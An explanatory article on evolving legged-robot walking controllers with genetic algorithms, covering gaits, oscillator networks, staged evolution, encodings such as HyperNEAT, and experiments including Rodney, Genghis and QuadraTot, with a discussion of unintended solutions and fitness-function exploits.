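# Evolving robot controllers with genetic algorithms: how walking emerges and what else can emerge with it

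## What it means to evolve a robot's controller

Evolutionary robotics uses a procedure modelled on natural selection, instead of an engineer, to design a robot's behaviour. For a legged robot, the procedure repeatedly tests many control programs, keeps the ones that carry the robot farthest, and copies those with random changes. The survey *Evolutionary robotics* describes the field's task more broadly, as designing sensors, body and control together, but much of the work on walking evolves only the control program for a fixed body.

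### Joints, motors and timing

The control program, or controller, turns time and sensor readings into motor commands. Hornby, Takamura and colleagues developed ways of walking for Sony's robot dog AIBO and its prototype. Their software computes a target position for each joint every eight milliseconds, and a chip then drives the motor until the joint reaches that position. An open-loop controller runs on a clock alone, while a closed-loop controller also adjusts its commands to sensor readings, such as those from touch sensors or a gyroscope.

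A degree of freedom is one independent way a mechanism can move; a simple hinge has one. A leg needs at least three to place its foot freely, according to Roth in *Systematic and Complete Enumeration of Statically Stable Multipod Gaits*. With three per leg, a four-legged robot has twelve degrees of freedom to control, and a six-legged robot has eighteen.

A controller that gives twelve joints a new target every eight milliseconds produces 1,500 numbers a second, and whether any one of them is right depends on the others and on the ground. A leg that lifts too early removes support the body needed while another leg was moving, and the same command moves the body differently on carpet than on tile. In *Generating walking behaviours in legged robots*, Reeve (1999) judged that the legged machines of Marc Raibert and his successors at MIT had come closest to a general-purpose walking controller,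 but noted that Raibert had crafted every controller by hand, which took a long time.

So hand design could work, and in 1999 it was still ahead of automated design. One reason to automate it was that, as Hornby and colleagues point out, each new prototype of a robot differs slightly from the last, so someone has to tune the old movements again. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands gave another reason in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*. They expected hand design to become prohibitively difficult as robots had to deal with their surroundings in more complex ways.

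### Tripod, wave, trot and pace

A gait is a repeating pattern of leg movements that moves a body. When moving fast, six-legged animals and robots mostly use the tripod gait, in which the front and rear legs on one side swing forward together with the middle leg on the other side while the remaining three legs hold the body up. In the slower wave gait, only one leg swings at a time, and the movement passes from back to front. Four-legged gaits include the trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, and the pace, in which the two legs on the same side move together.

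These patterns differ only in timing. Hornby and colleagues give each leg a phase, a number from 0 to 1 that marks when in the cycle the leg starts to swing.

| Gait | Right fore | Left fore | Right hind | Left hind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl (a four-legged wave gait) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Trot | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pace | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Whether the robot stays up depends on where its weight lies. Three feet on the ground form a triangle of support, and a body whose centre of mass moves outside the triangle is statically unstable and will fall unless its own motion saves it. Ting, Blickhan and Full (1994), in *Dynamic and static stability in hexapedal runners*, give a formula for the safety margin of a wave gait:

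S = (n / 4) × β − 3/4

Here n is the number of legs and β is the duty factor, the fraction of each stride that a leg spends on the ground. S is the shortest distance from the centre of mass to the front or rear edge of the support, measured in stride lengths. With six legs, S reaches zero at β = 1/2, so a hexapod can have half its legs in the air and still just balance. With four legs, β must be at least 3/4, so the robot can lift only one leg at a time.

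A gait is static if the robot could stop at any moment without falling, as in a crawl. Trots and paces are dynamic because only two feet are down at a time, too few to form a supporting triangle, so the robot has to keep moving to stay upright. This is a good reason why so many early walking robots had six legs.

### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm searches for solutions to a problem by breeding candidates. Each candidate is a string of bits or numbers, called the genome, and a rule called the encoding turns the genome into something a machine can run. In one example from *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995), a wheeled robot must find its way to an exit. Every two bits stand for one move (forward, backward, left or right), so 200 bits describe a route of 100 moves.

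The procedure starts with a population of random genomes. Each one gets a trial, and a fitness function turns the result into a score. For the robot in the maze, the score depends on how close to the exit it finishes. For a walking robot, the obvious score is the distance covered.

The program then selects pairs of parents at random, with better odds for higher scores, and it can draw the same genome more than once. Crossover cuts both parents at the same point and swaps the pieces. For example, cutting Mitchell's strings 10000100 and 11111111 after the third bit gives 10011111 and 11100100. Mutation flips a few bits at random, typically about one in a thousand. The children form the next generation, and the program runs the trials again. Many versions add elitism, which copies the best genome or genomes into the next generation unchanged so that they aren't lost in an unlucky draw.

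According to Mitchell, a typical run lasts 50 to 500 generations or more. This takes little time on a computer, but on a physical robot, even 50 generations of 30 controllers, each tested for one minute, require 25 hours of walking. Runs that use different random numbers also generally produce different results, so one successful run is weak evidence about the method.

### One generation by hand

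Take a six-legged robot that walks on two alternating tripods, and let its genome hold two numbers. The lag is the fraction of a cycle by which the second tripod trails the first. At 0.5 the tripods take turns evenly; at 0 all six legs lift together and the robot drops onto its belly. The stride is the length of each step in centimetres. A trial lasts ten strides, and the score is the distance covered. All the scores here are invented, and they follow an equally invented rule so that the reader can check them:

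score = 10 × stride × (1 − 2 × |lag − 0.5|)

| Genome | Lag | Stride (cm) | Invented score (cm) | Chance at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 4 | 8 | 8% |
| B | 0.45 | 3 | 27 | 28% |
| C | 0.70 | 8 | 48 | 51% |
| D | 0.90 | 6 | 12 | 13% |

A controller's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. C has 48 of the population's 95 points, or about half. Under elitism, the program first copies C into the new generation. Suppose the draw then pairs B with C. Crossover between the two numbers gives one child B's lag and C's stride, and the other C's lag and B's stride. A second draw pairs C with D, but only one place remains, so the program keeps just one of their two children. Mutation happens to change only this last child, shifting its lag from 0.70 to 0.65.

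| New genome | Lag | Stride (cm) | Invented score (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, unchanged | 0.70 | 8 | 48 |
| B's lag, C's stride | 0.45 | 8 | 72 |
| C's lag, B's stride | 0.70 | 3 | 18 |
| C's lag, D's stride, mutated | 0.65 | 6 | 42 |

The average score has risen from about 24 to 45 and the best from 48 to 72. The new best controller combines the good timing of B, which took tiny steps, with the long stride of C, whose steps were badly timed. The same cut produced a child worse than either parent, and that child will probably leave no offspring.

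Further generations would bring the lag close to 0.5, making the tripods alternate even though nobody programmed them to. The stride would also lengthen to whatever limit the encoding allows, because the invented scoring rule has no penalty for overreaching. A real robot would topple if its stride grew too long, and its score would drop.

### Scores without derivatives

Most machine learning today uses gradients. A gradient method calculates how much a small change in each number would change the score, then moves all the numbers in the direction of improvement. This is easy with the invented rule: starting from C, shortening the lag by 0.01 gains 1.6 centimetres, and lengthening the stride by 0.1 centimetres gains 0.6 centimetres. A physical robot has no such formula for its score. Its feet strike the floor, slip and catch, and a tiny change in timing can turn a step into a fall. A genetic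 algorithm needs only the score of each trial, but that score doesn't show which changes would improve it, so the search may need a great many trials. Reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves from reward by trial and error, can also work without a formula for the score, but it usually estimates a gradient from the trials.

### Ann Arbor, Berlin and Sussex

John Holland developed the genetic algorithm at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and set out its theory in a 1975 book. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Holland recalls that earlier attempts to combine evolution and computing had done poorly because they relied on mutation. He had become convinced that mating, which recombines whole groups of genes, was what mattered. In his scheme, mutation flips about one symbol in 10,000, mainly to keep the population from becoming too uniform to evolve further.

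Students at the Technical University of Berlin reached almost the opposite design at about the same time. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes how, in June 1964, they began adjusting a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. They changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new settings if they were no worse than the old ones. Otherwise they went back. There was one parent, one child and no mating. In the noisy air flow, this method outperformed two methods from numerical mathematics, one of which was gradient-oriented. The group later evolved a nozzle for hot water and steam that worked unexpectedly well, with a shape so strange that they took a while to understand why it worked.

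The Berlin results do not fit well with Holland's view that mutation alone does not generally advance a search. This is probably partly because the genomes were of different kinds. Flipping a bit can cause a large jump, whereas a real number can change by any amount. Schwefel found in 1965 that the two-rule procedure could get stuck when its variables moved in discrete steps, because all the neighbouring positions were worse, and the group turned to continuous variables. Robot researchers later borrowed freely from both traditions.

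Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that selection might produce machines too intricate for a human to design, but experiments on autonomous robots began only in the early 1990s. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1992), Harvey, Husbands and Cliff of the University of Sussex proposed a methodology for evolving the control systems of mobile robots. Rodney, a six-legged robot that evolved its walk, dates from the same year.

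### Genghis, which learned but did not evolve

Two years earlier, *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (Maes and Brooks, 1990) described how Genghis, a different six-legged robot at MIT, learned to walk. Its controller consisted of many small modules called behaviours, and the robot had to learn when to activate each one. Each behaviour kept its own record and tested whether its activity was associated with positive feedback, and under what conditions it brought positive feedback most reliably and negative feedback least. A wheel attached to the end of the robot supplied feedback on its movement. Genghis learned a tripod gait without a central program to coordinate its legs.

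Genghis did not use a genetic algorithm, because it was a single robot adjusting a single controller while it ran, with no population, genomes, parents or offspring. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, an earlier MIT paper by Brooks, describes a series of networks for a six-legged walker, each an extension of the one before. The word "Evolved" in its title adds to the confusion, because Brooks designed the networks himself.

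Genghis succeeded in good part because of its six-legged body. When Taylor tried the learning method on a simulated four-legged robot in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, the robot could not learn to coordinate its legs so that it never fell over. This is probably because, by the stability formula, a six-legged robot can lift three feet at once while staying stable, but a four-legged robot can lift only one.

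### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

No one specified which legs Genghis should move together or drew the shape of the Berlin nozzle. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes in which evolution inside a computer surprised its programmers. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is subjective to the experimenter. That makes surprise a poor guide to what a search has produced, because at least three different things can cause it.

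An unintended solution accomplishes the intended task in a way the designers did not foresee, as the Berlin nozzle did. A hypothetical robot evolved to cross a room, for example, might cross it backwards because its legs pull better than they push.

An exploit is a behavior that scores well without doing the task as intended. In another invented example, a robot is scored by how far a wheel trailing behind it turns, so it stands still and shakes the wheel round. Lehman and colleagues divide exploits into those caused by a fitness function that fails to express what the experimenter wanted and those caused by a bug in the software or hardware.

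A new capability is an ability that nobody selected for and that remains useful outside the trial that produced it. In a last invented example, a robot that evolved only to walk on a flat floor gets back on its feet when someone tips it over. Biologists have a related idea called exaptation, the reuse of a structure for a purpose other than the one it evolved for. According to a leading theory, feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped birds fly.

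These labels require different evidence. The designers' intention distinguishes an exploit from an unintended solution. They should write it down before the run, since people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A record of the original trials is not enough to establish a new capability. Someone has to test whether the ability is still useful in a situation that the fitness function never scored.

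## Rodney: a six-legged robot that evolved its walk

Rodney was a six-legged robot at the University of Southern California, in the style of the insect-like machines that Brooks built at MIT. Lewis, Fagg and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve the circuit that moved its legs. They presented the work at a conference in 1992 and in a 1994 book chapter, *Genetic Algorithms for Gait Synthesis in a Hexapod Robot*.

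Each leg had two motors, one to swing it forward and back and one to raise and lower it. That makes twelve degrees of freedom, six fewer than a hexapod needs to place all its feet freely. Each foot travels along an arc while the body should move in a straight line, so something has to slip or bend at every step. If a leg reaches 10 centimetres out from the body and swings 20 degrees either way, the arc departs from the straight line by about 6 millimetres. How much a foot slips depends on the floor, the load and the material of the foot, and a trial on the real machine includes these effects without having to estimate them, as a calculation would.

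Lewis and colleagues ran their trials on the robot itself. According to the encyclopedia article *Evolutionary robotics*, a workstation produced the controllers and downloaded each one to the robot, and a human observer scored the result.

### Two neurons for each leg

Rodney's controller resembles a central pattern generator (CPG), a circuit in animals that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Reeve describes how a cat with a severed spinal cord can still make walking movements if a simple signal excites the right circuits in the cord. Neuroscientists have mapped the neurons that make up these circuits in the lamprey, an eel-like fish. Vertebrates appear to have a small CPG for each muscle, connected so that together they produce a rhythm for the limb and then for the whole body.

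Rodney's network had a similar arrangement. Two artificial neurons formed an oscillator for each leg, one for the swing and one for the lift, and further connections linked the legs. The neurons were leaky integrators, which add up their inputs over time while gradually losing what they have stored. The usual equation for neuron i is:

τ × dmᵢ/dt = −mᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ × yⱼ) + bᵢ

Here mᵢ is the neuron's activation, and dmᵢ/dt is the rate at which it changes. The time constant τ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The output of neuron j is yⱼ, which rises with its activation along an S-shaped curve and levels off at both ends. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. The sign Σⱼ means the neuron adds up all these inputs, and bᵢ is a constant input that sets how easily the neuron becomes active. The term −mᵢ is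 the leak, which makes the activation fall by about 63% in each period of length τ when there is no input.

The signs of the two connections between a pair determine its timing.

| Connections between the pair | Timing |
|---|---|
| Both positive | Together |
| Both negative | Half a cycle apart |
| One positive, one negative | A quarter of a cycle apart |

Each leg's lift should peak a quarter of a cycle before the leg reaches its foremost position, so that the foot is highest halfway through its forward swing and lowest halfway through its backward push. If swing and lift peaked together, the foot would move up and down the same slanting line. It would touch the floor equally in both directions, and the robot would rock on the spot.

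One positive and one negative connection produce this delay because the neurons chase each other. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, and B inhibits A. When A becomes active, B builds up and then suppresses A. Without A's input, B fades, which frees A to recover, and the cycle starts again. For a symmetrical pair close to its resting state, the equations reduce to:

τ × du/dt = (a − 1) × u − c × v

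τ × dv/dt = (a − 1) × v + c × u

The variables u and v are the distances of A and B from their resting activations, c is the strength of the connections between the two neurons, and a is how strongly each neuron excites itself. If a is exactly 1, self-excitation cancels the leak, and one solution is u = cos(ct/τ) and v = sin(ct/τ), where t is time. The two waves are identical except that v is a quarter of a cycle behind u, and a full cycle takes 2πτ/c. The rhythm dies away if a is below 1, and if a is above 1 it grows until the S-shaped output curve limits it.

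If both connections have the same sign, this simple pair has no such solution and settles into a fixed state. The first two rows of the table therefore apply to units that already oscillate on their own, such as whole legs.

### From six oscillators to two tripods

A simple model of two oscillating legs ignores their neurons and records only D, the fraction of a cycle by which one leg trails the other. If the connections are equally strong in both directions, D changes according to

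dD/dt = −2k × sin(2πD)

where k is the strength of the connections. With a positive k, any small gap shrinks to zero and the legs move together. With a negative k, the gap moves towards 0.5: a gap of 0.4 widens and a gap of 0.6 narrows, so the legs end up taking turns.

Six legs need more connections, but only a few kinds. Suppose every connection between neighbouring legs on the same side has one strength, and every connection between opposite legs has another. A real controller needs to be more complex, but this simplified one shows how the signs of the two strengths alone can produce a tripod gait.

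| Neighbours on the same side | Opposite legs | Legs that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | All six |
| Positive | Negative | All three on one side |
| Negative | Positive | Front and rear pairs, alternating with the middle pair |
| Negative | Negative | Front and rear of one side with the middle of the other: a tripod |

With the first pattern, the robot drops onto its belly. The second puts all the supporting feet in a line along one side, and the third at times leaves only the two middle feet on the ground. Only the fourth gives a stable walk, so in this simplified network one in four pairs of signs is correct. Evolution still has to find suitable strengths and a good leg movement, but it does not have to find the pairing of the left front leg with the right middle one separately.

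The same kind of network can also produce a wave gait. If the connections keep neighbouring legs less than half a cycle apart, the lifting movement travels along the body instead of alternating between tripods. The designers therefore did not need to choose a gait in advance, but they did provide a circuit that could easily produce both familiar insect gaits.

### First a leg, then a walk

Evolving all of this at once is difficult at the start. If no genome makes a leg oscillate, no robot moves, whatever the connections between its legs, and every genome scores zero, so selection cannot favor any of them. *Progressive Design through Staged Evolution* (Téllez and Angulo, 2008) calls this the bootstrap problem, in which the early generations contain no simple solution with even a minimal score to guide the search.

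Lewis and colleagues dealt with this problem by dividing the run into two stages, a method known as staged evolution. The first stage aimed to produce a leg that oscillated. The observer scored the movement using a table from 0 to 60, so partial success could score points before the robot walked. In the second stage, the algorithm evolved the coordination between the legs, and the score was the distance the robot covered minus a penalty for turning.

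An invented example shows how much this could shorten the search. Suppose 1 in 100 random leg circuits produces a usable step, and 1 in 100 random sets of connections between legs produces a usable gait. If the two are independent, only 1 in 10,000 random genomes has both, so finding one takes about 10,000 trials. Searching for the leg first and then the connections takes about 100 trials each, or 200 in total. The reduction depends on the first stage producing a leg that is still useful in the second. A leg that swings well with no weight on it may slip when it has to push a body along.

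The population had only ten genomes of 65 bits each, and the two best passed unchanged into the next generation. The mutation rate was 0.04 and the crossover rate 0.1. These rates usually mean the chance that each bit changes and the chance that a pair of parents exchanges material. If that is the case here, mutation changes an average of 2.6 bits per child and leaves only one child in fourteen unchanged, while nine pairs of parents in ten exchange nothing.

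This differs greatly from Holland's scheme, which relied mainly on recombination, and the mutation rate is forty times the typical rate Mitchell gives. A high rate makes sense in such a small population because ten genomes soon come to resemble each other, leaving crossover little to recombine. Keeping the two elites unchanged protects the best results from mutation.

The first stage took 7 to 17 generations and the second took 10 to 35. Each generation had ten trials, so a complete run needed between 170 and 520 trials, some of which retested the elites. There are 2⁶⁵ possible genomes, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁹, so even the longest run could try at most about one in 70 quadrillion of them.

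That fraction makes the search look more remarkable than it was. Many different genomes produce practically the same walk, since a small change in a connection's strength may make no visible difference. The more relevant fraction is the share of possible genomes that produce a usable walk. A random sample of 520 genomes would have an even chance of including a solution that occurs once in 750. Selection can reach much rarer solutions by building on partial successes, but only if some exist. Rodney's designers had made them likely by wiring the neurons into oscillators and scoring the legs first.

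### Whether the stages were necessary

Lewis and colleagues credited the stages with helping the algorithm converge, but admitted they had not proved that staging speeds up the search. Proving it would require comparing staged runs with runs scored on walking from the start, using the same network and number of trials. It would also require several runs of each kind, because in Rodney's second stage the longest run took three and a half times as many generations as the shortest.

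Reeve doubted that staging was needed, and argued that it may even be inappropriate for a general-purpose walking controller. He used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve neural networks that made a range of simulated legged robots walk dynamically, which is harder to control than the static gaits of most earlier evolved walkers. His results are good evidence that a walk can evolve without stages, but they don't show that Rodney's could have, because simulated robots aren't damaged by falls and don't have to be put back on their feet by hand.

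Téllez and Angulo point out that Reeve also used symmetry in his controllers to reduce the number of possibilities and avoid useless controllers at the start. They find that the other methods they review all bring in human knowledge too, for example through the order of the tasks, the wiring or the starting population.

Téllez and Angulo consider such help unavoidable for a complex robot with a fixed body and task. Their method gives every sensor and motor a small neural network. The designer first chooses a few sensors and motors and a simple task related to the final one, and their networks evolve together until they do the task reasonably well. The designer then adds more sensors and motors with their own networks, and sometimes sets a harder task. Evolution adjusts only the new networks and their connections to the old ones, and the process repeats until the controller is complete. They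 applied this method to Sony's robot dog AIBO, using more than 20 sensors and motors.

Because the earlier networks stay fixed, the algorithm has fewer numbers to search at each stage and starts from a controller that already earns a score. But a poor choice in an early stage also stays fixed. More generally, Téllez and Angulo acknowledge that the more knowledge a designer puts in, the less room the algorithm has to find a solution the designer does not already know. A walk that emerges from heavily guided evolution is therefore less surprising than one from an open search, even if it looks lifelike.

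Evolution can also be staged by making the task harder in steps, instead of evolving the controller in parts. According to the survey *Evolutionary robotics*, the Sussex group took one population through a series of increasingly difficult environments, each with its own fitness function. The robot's camera moved on an overhead gantry, and its tasks included approaching a white triangle while ignoring a white rectangle. For Rodney, an equivalent would have been to score any movement of the body first, then distance, and then distance in a straight line. With this method, experimenters don't have to decide which part of the controller to evolve first, but the bootstrap problem remains if random controllers cannot pass even the easiest test.

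### What surprised the experimenters

One of three outcomes that surprised Lewis and colleagues was that robots with a wave gait and robots with a tripod gait coexisted in the population for some generations. With only ten genomes, a slightly better gait should soon crowd out the other. The two probably scored about equally at first, perhaps because the early tripod walkers were so clumsy that they lost the advantage of their faster gait. Both gaits did the task as intended and were already known from insects. They count at most as weak cases of an unintended solution, because nobody had specified which gait should appear.

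The second surprise was that Rodney walked better backwards than forwards. Whether this counts as an unintended solution or an exploit depends on how the task is worded. If the task was to cover ground, it is clearly an unintended solution, because the robot really walked, though its designers had not expected it to walk better in that direction. A high score for walking backwards would be an exploit if the task was to walk head first.

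The third outcome was an exploit under either wording. When the experimenters measured distance at the robot's tail and did not penalise turning, Rodney swung its rear end round instead of walking. This increased the measured distance without moving the robot forward. If a body of length L pivots about its front end through an angle θ, the tail finishes at a straight-line distance of 2L × sin(θ/2) from where it started. A turn of 60 degrees therefore counts as one body length, and a half turn counts as two.

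This pivot can score at most two body lengths, so a competent walker would eventually beat it, but early generations have no competent walkers. A controller that swings the tail can take over a population of ten long before any other controller walks two body lengths, and its descendants then have to give up a good score to become walkers. Measuring at the middle of the body would halve the reward for the pivot without removing it. A penalty for turning addresses the fault directly, because it lowers the pivot's score without affecting straight walking. The fault was in the fitness function, since the hardware and the measurement both worked correctly.

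None of the three is a new capability. Walking backwards comes closest, because a robot that could also reverse would be more useful than one that could only go forwards. But the second stage selected for covering ground, and better backward walking in those trials is not evidence of an ability beyond what they tested. A controller that kept the robot walking after it lost a leg would have been a candidate, if no trial had ever scored a damaged robot.

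### How much Rodney established

The Rodney experiment showed that a genetic algorithm could find a working gait on a physical hexapod in a few hundred trials. It is weaker evidence of what evolution could do without help, because the designers supplied the two-neuron oscillators and the order of the stages, and a 65-bit genome has little room to describe six legs separately. Six legs also made the problem easier. Reeve judged that evolved controllers had generally been a step backwards in sophistication, because most produced only static walking.

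A human observer can recognise that a leg is almost making a step, and can notice that a high-scoring robot is merely spinning. But observers tire, and two of them may give the same twitching leg different marks. Inconsistent marks matter more in a population of ten than in one of a thousand, because a single lucky score can make a poor genome one of the two elites. Other groups soon removed the observer. In 1994, Floreano and Mondada let a small wheeled robot called Khepera evolve without human intervention.

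Small populations were also practical because trials on real robots are slow and wear out the hardware. In *Evolution of Efficient Gait with an Autonomous Biped Robot Using Visual Feedback*, Wolff and Nordin (2002) used 30 genomes on a 28-centimetre humanoid called elvina. They paused for about 15 minutes after every four trials, mainly to keep the motors from overheating. Over six months of designing gaits by hand and testing the algorithm, they still had to replace both knee motors three times. They started the search around a gait they had developed by hand, which is another way to avoid a first generation in which nothing works.

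Wolff and Nordin call the work at Southern California the first attempt to evolve gaits on a real robot. Lewis and colleagues do not make that claim in their 1994 chapter, but it is plausible. Genghis had learned to walk on real legs in 1990, but without a genetic algorithm. The encyclopedia article *Evolutionary robotics* lists four pioneering groups, and the earliest work it cites from any of them is the 1992 Southern California paper. The 1994 work it describes from the groups in Lausanne and Sussex used a wheeled robot and a gantry. Rodney is therefore probably the first physical robot to have evolved its walk, though an earlier experiment may be missing from the article.

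## What the genome describes, and how much of the walk is built in

Rodney's genome set the connection strengths in a circuit that its designers had already wired to oscillate. Other experimenters built in more of the walk, or much less. In the AIBO experiments, the genome held the settings of a gait that someone had already laid out. At the other extreme, a genome can list the angle of every joint at every moment, and then nothing in the encoding makes the legs repeat a movement or coordinate with each other. The encoding therefore determines which walks a search can find and strongly affects how many trials the search needs.

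### Lists of timed commands

In a cyclic genetic algorithm, each gene is a command to the legs and the number of times to repeat it. After the last gene, the robot returns to an earlier one and repeats the loop from there. Angliss and Parker report in *Coevolving Hexapod Legs to Generate Tripod Gaits* that Parker and Rawlins used this method in 1996 to learn how a hexapod should coordinate the forward, backward, up and down movements of its legs. The designer builds in the repetition, and evolution has to find what each leg does at each stage of the cycle and how long that stage lasts.

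In an invented example, each of six legs can only go up or down and forward or back, so one command takes 12 bits and a loop of two commands takes 24. Of the roughly 16.8 million possible loops, exactly two make a perfect forward tripod gait, one for each tripod that could swing first. Many of the others move the robot a little, so selection can build on them. But nothing in the list links legs that should move together, such as the left front and right middle, so the bits for each leg have to reach the right values separately. In the simplified version of Rodney's network, by contrast, one in four combinations of signs produced a tripod.

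A list of commands is easy to read because it shows which leg moves when. It is also open-loop, so a robot that stumbles carries on with the next command. Parker later evolved the walk in two stages, as Rodney's designers had.

Zykov, Bongard and Lipson (2004), in *Evolving Dynamic Gaits on a Physical Robot*, assumed only that the movement should be rhythmic. Their genetic algorithm shaped both the speed and the pattern of an open-loop gait, and every trial ran on a robot driven by compressed air. Every gait repeats, so it is hard to assume less and still be sure of getting one.

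### Networks that have to find their own rhythm

A continuous-time recurrent neural network leaves even the repetition to evolution. "Recurrent" means that the connections form loops, so activity can keep circulating after an input has stopped. "Continuous-time" means that the neurons change smoothly according to a differential equation instead of in steps. Beer and Gallagher (1992), in *Evolving Dynamical Neural Networks for Adaptive Behavior*, evolved such networks to make a simulated six-legged insect walk. Their equation for neuron i is:

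τᵢ × dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ × σ(yⱼ − θⱼ) + Iᵢ(t)

This is the leaky-integrator equation for Rodney's neurons in slightly different notation, with yᵢ for the activation and wⱼᵢ for the connection from neuron j to neuron i. Each neuron now has its own time constant, and a threshold θⱼ inside the S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), replaces the constant input. The new term, Iᵢ(t), is input from outside the network, such as a sensor reading.

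The wiring was much less specific than Rodney's. Each leg had five neurons, each connected to itself and to the other four. That makes 25 connection strengths, five thresholds and five time constants, plus five strengths for the connections from a sensor that measured the leg's angle. None of these 40 numbers represents a rhythm. But Beer and Gallagher made the task easier by giving all six legs copies of the same network, so only one leg's network and the connections between legs had to evolve.

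They evolved controllers under three conditions, and the insect learned to walk in all of them.

| Angle sensors during evolution | Where the rhythm came from | Effect of removing the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | The network and the moving leg together | Walking stopped |
| Absent | The network alone, a central pattern generator | None, as it had never used them |
| Sometimes on | The network, with its timing adjusted by the sensors | Walking continued |

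Analysis showed that the networks in the first row came to rest if the leg's angle stayed fixed. They produced a rhythm only while the leg moved and the sensor fed that movement back to them.

A single neuron shows how this can happen. With no input, a neuron that excites itself with strength 8 and has a threshold of 4 has two stable states, one near 0.2 and one near 7.8. An input above about 1.07 removes the low state, and an input below about −1.07 removes the high one. Between these values, the neuron stays in whichever state it is already in.

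Suppose the high state presses the foot down and pushes the leg back, and the low state lifts the foot and swings the leg forward. The sensor's input is 2 when the leg is fully forward and −2 when it is fully back. Starting in the high state, the neuron pushes the leg back until the input falls below −1.07. The high state then disappears, the neuron drops to the low state, and the leg swings forward until the input exceeds 1.07 and the neuron jumps back to the high state. The leg keeps stepping this way, but the neuron has no rhythm of its own, so the stepping stops if someone holds the leg still.

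So the same 40 numbers could produce three quite different mechanisms, and the trial conditions determined which one appeared. When the sensors never failed, controllers lost no fitness by depending on them. A broad encoding makes a sturdier mechanism possible, but that mechanism is unlikely to evolve unless the trials reward it.

Angliss and Parker built in less of the walk in 2023. Their simulated hexapod has a separate network for each leg, again with five neurons, and the six networks can all differ. Each network can also select from 16 horizontal and 16 vertical positions, so it controls the leg's speed as well as its direction. The six networks take up 2,070 bits, compared with Rodney's 65.

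A single genetic algorithm would have great difficulty with a genome that long, so Angliss and Parker used six, one for each leg. To test a left front leg, the program attaches it to a reference robot made of the best legs from the other five populations and measures how far the whole robot walks. At regular intervals, the program replaces the reference legs with the current best ones. This method, called cooperative coevolution, reliably produced a stable tripod gait, so the tripod evidently doesn't depend on giving every leg the same network. The evidence comes only from a simple simulation of flat ground, modelled on an actual robot.

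### HyperNEAT: one small function for all the connections

An animal has no separate gene for each of its nerve connections. *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding* (Lee, Yosinski and colleagues, 2013) explains that the concentrations of certain chemicals vary across an embryo and determine what type of cell develops at each place. A generative encoding imitates this by reusing a short description for many parts, whereas a direct encoding, such as a list of connection strengths, describes each part separately.

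HyperNEAT is a generative encoding for neural networks. Each neuron of the controller has a fixed position in an imaginary space. The genome is a small network of mathematical functions, such as sine waves and bell curves. For every possible pair of neurons, the program feeds their positions into this small network, and the output is the strength of the connection between them. If the output is too close to zero, the program leaves the connection out.

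The controller that Lee and colleagues used has input, hidden and output grids, each of three by four neurons. Connecting every neuron to every neuron in the next grid takes 288 connections. A direct encoding would need a number for each connection, while a HyperNEAT genome can describe them all with a handful of functions.

It also makes symmetry easy to produce. In a simplified, invented example, each leg has a single connection to a shared clock. A connection strength of 1 makes the leg move with the clock, and −1 makes it move half a cycle later. The left legs are at x = −1, the right legs at x = 1, the hind legs at y = −1 and the front legs at y = 1.

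| Function | Left fore | Right fore | Left hind | Right hind | Gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All legs together |
| sin(πx/2) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Pace |
| sin(πy/2) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Front legs, then hind legs |
| sin(πx/2) × sin(πy/2) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Trot |

One extra factor in the function turns the pace into a trot. With a direct encoding, two numbers would have to change sign at once, and in a network with many connections per leg, dozens could have to. The function can also contain exceptions. For example, a small added term in y would make the hind legs differ slightly from the front ones while keeping left and right the same.

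The small network evolves by an older algorithm called NEAT, which begins with very simple networks and adds parts by mutation. NEAT shields new designs from competition for a while so that evolution can tune them. It also records when each part arose, which allows sensible crossover between networks of different shapes.

*Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* compares HyperNEAT with two direct encodings and attributes HyperNEAT's success with simulated four-legged robots to the way it exploits regularity. In the work by Lee and colleagues, however, the designers supplied the rhythm by giving the HyperNEAT controller a sine and a cosine wave, a periodic input that Beer and Gallagher's networks did not have.

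### QuadraTot: the ranking changes with the number of trials

QuadraTot is a 3D-printed four-legged robot with two motors in each leg and one that twists the body along its midline. Its designs are open source, and several groups have used it to test ways of finding a gait. In *Evolving Robot Gaits in Hardware*, Yosinski and colleagues (2011) used HyperNEAT to evolve gaits on the robot itself, with nine genomes per generation for 20 generations, or 180 trials per run. The fastest evolved gait reached 9.7 centimetres a second, compared with 5.8 for the best gait that people had designed and a program had then tuned.

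A much simpler encoding soon did better. In *Learning Fast Quadruped Robot Gaits with the RL PoWER Spline Parameterization*, Shen, Yosinski and colleagues (2012) described each motor's movement by a smooth curve through three points, repeated every 1.8 seconds. They left the midline motor unused, so 24 numbers described the whole gait. A reinforcement learning method adjusted these numbers over 300 trials per run, and the fastest gait reached about 11 centimetres a second.

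Shen and colleagues report that the best gaits from three runs of their curve-based method averaged 7.62 centimetres a second, with a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 6.28 for HyperNEAT. This is weak evidence that curves are better. Their runs were also longer, the learning method was different, and a filter prevented the most violent combinations of joint positions. They acknowledged that it would be difficult to gather enough trials on a physical robot to rank the methods properly.

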